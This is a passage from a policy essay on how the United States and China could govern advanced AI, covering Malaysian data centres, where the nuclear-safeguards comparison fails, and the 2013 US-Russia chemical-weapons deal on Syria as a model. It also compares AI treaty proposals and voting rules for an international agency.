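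Malaysia also doesn't yet know how much the rule affects it. Johari's ministry has no details of the data centres' Chinese customers, and operators never had to disclose them, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said some operators provide only the building and its power, and may not know who uses the chips. The government expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027 that would make data centres report their electricity use and chip imports.

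That law would give Malaysia some of the information it would need to check compliance with an international agreement. It would also make Malaysia's consent more valuable, because the government would hold records that neither the United States nor China could get from satellites.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. Both are scarce and countable. But the plutonium-239 used in weapons has a half-life of 24,000 years, while an AI chip is out of date within a few years. A treaty that limited a country to a fixed number of chips would allow it more compute with each new generation, so negotiators would have to limit computing capacity instead.

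Nuclear material also continues to limit a country after its first bomb, because each further bomb needs more of it, whereas a trained model can be copied for almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit a second can transfer it in a little over two hours, and a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has just enough memory to run it. The American rule starts at about 750 chips, and a threshold as low as eight would be impractical because it would cover a large number of ordinary businesses.

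Responsibility is easier to assign for nuclear material than for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state answers for the nuclear material on its territory, even if a private company owns it. AI development is often split among several countries. The model's developer might be Chinese, the company renting the chips Singaporean, the data centre Malaysian and the chips American. The November rule assigns responsibility by the location of the customer's ultimate parent company. A treaty modelled on nuclear safeguards would assign it to Malaysia as the data centre's host, but Malaysia does not yet know who the customers are.

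Nuclear tests are also much easier to detect than AI training runs, because instruments in other countries can record the shaking from an underground explosion. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data centre that answers customers' questions. Training can cause sudden swings in power use when thousands of chips pause together, and an electricity company might notice them, but operators already try to smooth these swings to protect the grid. An inspector outside the building could therefore mistake training for ordinary use, or the reverse.

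The comparison with nuclear inspection works best for chip factories and the largest clusters, which inspectors could monitor. It offers little guidance on controlling a model after its release, a problem nuclear inspectors never had to solve.

### What the two could do alone

| Task | Could the two powers do it alone? | Whose consent they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Set rules for their own laboratories and report accidents | Yes | Nobody else's |
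| Declare and inspect large runs on their own territory | Yes, if each accepts the other's inspectors or sealed instruments | Nobody else's |
| Hold back their own companies' open models | Yes, for future releases | Nobody else's |
| Account for all new advanced chips | In part | Taiwan's and South Korea's, and for chipmaking equipment, the Netherlands' and Japan's |
| Inspect data centres in other countries | No | Each host country's |
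| Stop another country from training a frontier model | For a while, by denying it chips | That country's, once it has enough hardware |

The tasks that the two states could carry out without other countries' consent would cover most of the present danger from the largest training runs. These tasks would not be easy, because each government would have to give its rival some access to its own leading companies, but other countries' refusal to take part would not prevent them.

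The two powers would probably need outside help first with accounting for chips. Washington can get sales records from American companies and pressure TSMC, but Beijing would have little reason to believe American figures for the chips that American laboratories buy. Washington would be equally suspicious of Chinese figures for Chinese factories. Each side would want to check the other's figures against records from equipment makers and chip factories in third countries, whose governments could refuse to share commercial secrets with either power.

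Because of data centres abroad, the two powers would need other states' cooperation sooner than the shares of world compute suggest. If they limited training runs at home, a company in either country could move a run to Malaysia or the Gulf. The United States can use its export rule to look for Chinese customers there, but China has no comparable way to check on American companies in the same data centres. Both powers would trust a limit only if inspectors could visit those sites, and Malaysia could refuse to let them in.

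## How a deal between two powers becomes a wider mandate: Syria in 2013 and proposals for AI

The United States and China would need Malaysia's consent to inspect its data centres. The United States and Russia faced a similar problem in Syria in September 2013 and solved it through two international bodies. They agreed between themselves how to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and 13 days later Syria was legally required to give them up under international inspection.

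### From Geneva to New York in 13 days

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area around Damascus. They killed at least 1,144 people by one count and as many as 1,466 by another, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and prepared to bomb it. On 9 September a reporter asked the American secretary of state, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but obviously wasn't going to. Later that day Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, made much the same proposal in earnest.

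Syria was one of the few countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 12 September it told the UN that it would start applying the convention early, and on 14 September it submitted the papers to join, according to the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). That day Kerry and Lavrov finished three days of talks in Geneva and published their plan. Lavrov said he had not spoken to Syrian officials while negotiating.

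On 17 September the two governments submitted the plan to the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention from The Hague. Two days later Syria gave the OPCW a first list of its weapons, and the American and Russian ambassadors sent the plan to the UN (United Nations, *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives*, 2013). The OPCW's council adopted its decision at 22:38 GMT on 27 September, according to *Chemical arms watchdog adopts Syria plan ahead of UN vote* (Astro Awani, 2013). The Security Council met in New York 97 minutes later and passed resolution 2118 by 15 votes to none.

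The two governments still disagreed about who had fired the rockets. American officials welcomed the UN inspectors' report on the attack, while Russian officials dismissed it and blamed the rebels (*Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms*, Arms Control Today, 2013). The governments could agree to remove the weapons partly because the plan did not say who had used them.

### What the two powers settled and what the others added

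OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) reproduces the plan agreed by the United States and Russia. Syria had a week to list its weapons and had to let inspectors visit any site. It was to destroy its production equipment by November and eliminate everything else by the middle of 2014, sending as much as possible abroad. The two governments also promised to draft the OPCW's decision, so the other 39 members of its council started from a text they had not written.

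The council's decision required inspections to begin by 1 October and inspectors to visit every listed site within 30 days. Any member of the convention could name a further site, which the inspectors then had to visit unless consultations settled the matter or the OPCW's director-general thought a visit unwarranted. This meant that a country such as Peru could press a suspicion about Syria without first persuading the United States or Russia. All members would receive Syria's declarations within five days, under rules on confidentiality. If the director-general reported a delay, the council would meet within 24 hours.

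The Security Council added powers that the OPCW lacked. The Council's decisions bind every UN member, so Syria could not escape its duties by leaving the convention. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013), inspectors could also question individuals, rebel groups had to cooperate, and every state had to stop its nationals from buying chemical weapons from Syria.

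The resolution also authorised other countries to take the weapons and carry them away. Without that clause, the plan would have faced a legal problem, because the convention forbids its members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone. The two powers could not have waived this rule for the countries that later supplied the ships.

Members of the Security Council disagreed about how much say they had in the resolution. Guatemala's foreign minister, Fernando Carrera, said his country would have liked "a greater opportunity to participate" in writing it. Argentina's foreign minister, Héctor Timerman, said his country had decided to sponsor the resolution because it reflected concerns and proposals from various members (UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2013)). Both may be right, since members could add to the text but nobody changed the timetable that Kerry and Lavrov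 had set.

### Why Syria's consent mattered

The OPCW had no authority over Syria until Syria joined the convention, which would normally have taken effect for Syria only on 14 October. Syria applied it early, which let the inspectors start two weeks sooner. The OPCW's council had to invite Syria to its meeting as a state outside the convention, and recorded that the invitation set no precedent (OPCW (2013)).

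The plan depended on Syria's cooperation, although in theory the Security Council could have imposed it. The inspectors were working in the middle of a civil war, and Syrian soldiers had to pack the chemicals and drive them to the port of Latakia. A hostile government could have made the work impossible without using force.

Syria consented under threat. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that Assad had little choice, since the weapons had become a liability and only giving them up could save him from air strikes. France's foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, told the Security Council that the threat of strikes had produced the result. Syria could perhaps have argued that the threat made its consent void, but Assad never tried. He told Russian television that he had acted because of Russia's proposal, not American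 threats, which saved his pride and made his consent harder to challenge.

Russia's part was as important as the American threat of force. Russia was Assad's main protector and arms supplier, so he could not expect it to shield him if he refused a plan it had written. The United States alone could have bombed him but probably could not have got inspectors into his bases.

### What left Syria and what stayed behind

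Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian ships began collecting the most dangerous of them from Latakia in January 2014. The last load left on 23 June, months behind the interim deadlines but a week before the final one. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, took on about 600 tonnes in an Italian port and neutralised them at sea. Plants in Britain, Finland, Germany and the United States dealt with the rest, some of it well after the deadline. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared (OPCW (2025)).

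Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete, although it seemed candid because it listed more than the roughly 1,000 tonnes that American and Russian officials had estimated beforehand. Syria first disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites and later admitted omissions, according to Al-Bab (2025). By January 2026 it had declared 26 sites, and inspectors had information suggesting there might be more than 100 others (Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026)).

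Inspectors had been asking about these gaps since 2014. By June 2025 they had listed 26 problems with the declaration, of which 19 were still unresolved (Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025)). Although the inspectors had the right to visit any site, they could not force Assad's officials to tell them which sites to visit.

Inspectors made faster progress after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW and the new government found dozens of undeclared munitions (Guldogan (2026), in *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*). Syria corrected its declaration in June and destroyed 42 aerial bombs in August. It has also handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. According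 to SANA, Syria's state news agency, OPCW director-general Sabrina Dallafior told member states that in early November inspectors identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

Syria now wants a timetable for completing its chemical disarmament and an end to the exceptional measures of 2013 (Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*). Its new government appears to have cooperated in good faith, but it is still subject to special rules that the United States and Russia drafted for the government it overthrew.

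### How the joint investigation ended

Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. Chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014, while ships were still collecting the declared stockpile. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Rights groups have documented well over 200 chemical attacks during the war, including those before 2013.

In Resolution 2118, the Security Council promised "measures under Chapter VII", meaning sanctions or force, if Syria failed to comply. Kerry told the Council in 2013 that the resolution "would be enforced". Lavrov told the same meeting that the text did not allow automatic coercion and that violations would have to be "100 per cent proved". Lavrov had the better legal argument, because the Council could act only by voting again, and Russia could veto that vote.

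The United States and Russia did agree on a way to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks. In August 2015 they negotiated a resolution creating a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW, and the Security Council passed it unanimously. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent.

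In February 2017, after the first of these findings, Western governments asked the Council for sanctions on people and companies linked to the Syrian programme. Nine members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the draft resolution. Russia later rejected the finding on Khan Shaykhun, and between 24 October and 17 November 2017 it vetoed three attempts to extend the investigators' mandate. The mechanism closed after little more than two years. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in April 2017 and struck again with Britain and France a year later, each time without the Council's permission.

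The OPCW's members decide by two-thirds majority and no country has a veto, so the organisation could carry on without Russian agreement. In November 2016 its executive council adopted a decision on the joint mechanism's reports with 28 votes in favour, the minimum for a two-thirds majority of its 41 members, and four against, including Russia and China (OPCW (2026)). In June 2018 the full membership voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify attackers. In April 2021 it suspended Syria's vote after investigators confirmed further use of sarin and chlorine (Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026)).

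No one has shown that these votes stopped any attacks. But they kept inspectors investigating for a decade, with their files and questions ready when a new government opened the sites. In September 2026, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, still spoke of "reasonable doubts" about the findings against Assad (The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026)).

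### What an AI deal would have to do differently

Other two-power deals could follow the same sequence as the Syrian one. Two governments agree on a text, a wider body with legal authority adopts it, and inspectors who answer to that body carry it out. If the inspected state resists, enforcing the text requires the two governments to agree again. In Syria, the wider body could continue inspecting and judging after the two powers fell out, but it could not punish violations without their agreement.

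The United States and Russia gave up none of their own weapons in the 2013 deal on Syria. An AI agreement between the United States and China would mainly restrict those two countries, because they own most of the systems that inspectors would need to see. Russia blocked punishment of Syria, its client, whereas China or the United States would be voting on its own punishment.

The OPCW was also ready to act in 2013, with inspectors, laboratories and a treaty that nearly every country had joined. The closest equivalents in AI are national institutes that test models, and they depend on companies for access. In September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute told members of parliament that Anthropic had not given its Mythos 5.1 model to any such institute outside the United States for advance testing (Reporter.gr, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*).

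It isn't clear which body would adopt an American-Chinese text on AI. China's World AI Cooperation Organization is one candidate, but Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that others see it as a rival to American-led efforts, so Washington would be unlikely to take a joint text there. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in July 2026, ended with a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing initiatives (Chatham House, *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, 2026). That would help governments share information but wouldn't give inspectors any rights.

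The 2013 agreement came quickly because of a crisis, the chemical attack on Ghouta. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) examines how a crisis could also lead to coordination on AI. It warns that rapid progress may be politically possible only once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. Ghouta fits that pattern, but the agreement also depended on a treaty that already defined chemical weapons and set out how to inspect for them. If a serious AI accident happened tomorrow, diplomats would first have to write comparable definitions and inspection rules.

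The OPCW's decision says that it "does not create any precedent for the future". The same night, Kerry called the Security Council's resolution "precedent-setting".

### Proposals that start with Washington and Beijing

*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an October 2026 opinion article in The Indian Express, proposes several layers of rules instead of a single treaty. National laws would bind the laboratories. Governments would agree on which capability levels trigger tests before release, and would have to report incidents across borders. A scientific panel would establish the facts. An agency like the IAEA would monitor computing power and inspect only the most capable systems. The article calls the American-Chinese incident channel the "minimum foundation" and argues that it should grow into a multilateral arrangement.

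It also draws a lesson from UN talks on cyberattacks. A small expert group that began in 2004 took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary rules of behaviour. The group deadlocked two years later, and in 2018 the United States and Russia each sponsored a separate UN track. Both tracks reaffirmed the rules in 2021, but they remain voluntary. The article concludes that rivals have to take part in the talks and that AI cannot wait a decade for rules. The case also shows that two powers can disagree over a set of rules while both still endorse it, perhaps because the rules constrain them so little.

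In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a far stricter plan with draft treaty articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is 1/500 of a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The coalition would also track every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

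Given these numbers, the coalition could not stay small for long. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would reach the limit in 39 days, while 16 would need about five years. Companies and universities in dozens of countries have clusters of several hundred chips. A ban that covered only American and Chinese clusters would leave out the rest, so the two powers would need other governments to join almost at once.

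Britain wants to start with a wider group of countries rather than a deal between two powers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the G20 will agree on a safety "pact" for AI at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. An official involved compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing", but the pact would still need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what form it will take, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report that relays Politico. Burnham's government is likely to begin with private talks, and may not make any real move when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami this month.

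| | The Indian Express' layers | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Burnham's pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Middle powers, building on the American-Chinese channel | A coalition that the United States and China lead | Britain, as president of the G20 |
| Who votes | No voting rule | Coalition members, with the two powers in the lead | G20 members, by consensus |
| Who inspects | An IAEA-type agency, for the most capable systems only | A technical body of the coalition, which tracks chips and their use | Undecided |
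| What other states receive | Shared incident reports and a part in setting the tests | Protection from a dangerous system, and continued use of today's AI | Common standards |
| What happens to hold-outs | No penalty | Loss of AI chips, and possibly stronger measures | No penalty so far |

None of the three relies on existing inspectors. In a 2025 paper on a conditional AI safety treaty, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten suggested a quicker start, in which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and have the authority to pause development. An institute in Singapore or London might seem less threatening to Beijing than an American one. It would still need access to the companies, and if they can refuse, the network has no more power than Britain's institute had over Mythos 5.1.

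Other states would probably ask for more than these plans offer them. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* argues that middle powers above all need guaranteed access to the best models, and warns that a state dependent on Washington or Beijing for access could be coerced. The Indian Express says India should support oversight only if it gets fair access to computing power and models. In 2013, the only comparable benefit Syria received was the cancellation of an air strike.

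States that refuse to take part are the hardest problem for any such plan. Scher and colleagues allow for protective action, up to and including sabotage or force, against a state that continues dangerous work. Such force would be unlawful unless the Security Council authorised it or a state could credibly claim self-defence. The layered proposal has no penalty and relies on states wanting to join. It warns that a regime without China would become a Western club and encourage China to set up a rival.

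### Three voting rules for a board of 35

Suppose an AI agency has a 35-member board, as the IAEA does, and the United States and China both sit on it. The board's rule for making decisions matters more than its size.

| Rule | What a motion needs | Both powers and 15 others in favour | One power and 29 others in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all members | 24 votes | Fails, with 17 | Passes, with 30 |
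| Consent of both powers | 2 votes, from the two powers | Passes | Fails |
| Consent of both powers and a majority of the other 33 | 19 votes, including both powers | Fails, with 15 of the 17 others it needs | Fails, with one power against |

The two powers and 15 other members might want to ban every country from publishing the weights of powerful models, while the remaining 18 members depend on open models and vote against the ban. If the two powers' consent is enough, the board adopts the ban even though most of its members oppose it, which is what critics mean by a condominium. The motion fails under the other two rules, but the two powers lose little because they can still restrict their own companies.

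If the board had evidence of a secret training run in China, the United States and 29 others might vote to declare a breach, with China voting against. A two-thirds rule would allow the finding, but both rules that require the consent of the two powers would let China block it. The United States could do the same if the run were American.

A simple fix is to bar the accused power from voting on its own case. Under the third rule, the finding would then need the votes of the other power and 17 of the remaining 33, and it would have 29. The UN Charter has a weaker version of this idea. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

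Under a two-thirds rule, 24 of the other 33 members could order an inspection of every American and Chinese laboratory, even if both powers voted against it. Neither power would be likely to join an agency that could do this, and one that had joined would probably leave after the first such vote.

The Syrian case combined two of these rules. The OPCW's council decided by a two-thirds majority. The Security Council needed nine votes and no veto, which resembles the third rule but with five privileged members instead of two. An AI agency could divide its decisions in the same way. A two-thirds majority would be enough to send inspectors and state what they found, while new limits and penalties would need the consent of both powers. The United States and China could then each block penalties against themselves, but could not keep a breach off the record.

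### "Two are enough"

Supporters of a purely bilateral arrangement would object that a wider body slows everything down and lets other states add demands. The Syrian case weakens the objection about speed, since two institutions adopted the text in 13 days. But the other states approved it so quickly because it concerned someone else's weapons. An AI text that affected Indian or French companies would take longer, and the failed talks on radiological weapons show how long other states can hold out for something they want.

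Advocates of a two-power deal have a better case on secrecy. In 2013 every member of the OPCW was entitled to receive Syria's declaration within five days. Neither the United States nor China would send some 190 governments a list of its laboratories and their security arrangements. An AI agency would therefore have to give most members only the inspectors' conclusions, as the Trilateral Initiative planned to do with its green light.

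In 2013 the two powers also needed practical help from other countries, including Scandinavian ships, an Italian port, and British, Finnish and German plants. Two powers overseeing AI would need help from chip factories and foreign data centres outside their control. Governments that are asked for such help usually want a vote in return, or at least a legal reason they can show their parliaments.

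### "Every state should have an equal vote"

Supporters of equal votes can quote Guatemala. By the time the other Security Council members saw the resolution on Syria, the United States and Russia had settled its purpose and dates, and rejecting it would have meant another war. If Washington and Beijing brought a finished AI text to the UN after an accident, other governments would face a similar choice.

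One answer is to let the two powers write an emergency text that expires. The OPCW's council did not settle the detailed schedule for destroying Syria's weapons until 15 November 2013 (OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013)), so other members had seven more weeks to influence how Syria would disarm. An AI text could go further and lapse after three years unless the wider body renewed it. The two powers would then have to offer something to win renewal, as the nuclear powers did in 1995.

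Advocates of equal votes also rightly object that a veto for the two leading powers protects them and their friends, as Russia's veto protected Assad. But equal votes would not have protected the people of Khan Shaykhun either, because the majority in the OPCW had no army and no power to impose sanctions, and the governments with armies used them without asking the majority. The majority could decide what inspectors would examine and whether to publicly name a perpetrator, and it used that power against the wishes of two permanent members of the Security Council. A government that wants equal votes on AI would gain more by insisting on them for those decisions than for penalties that only Washington and Beijing could carry out.
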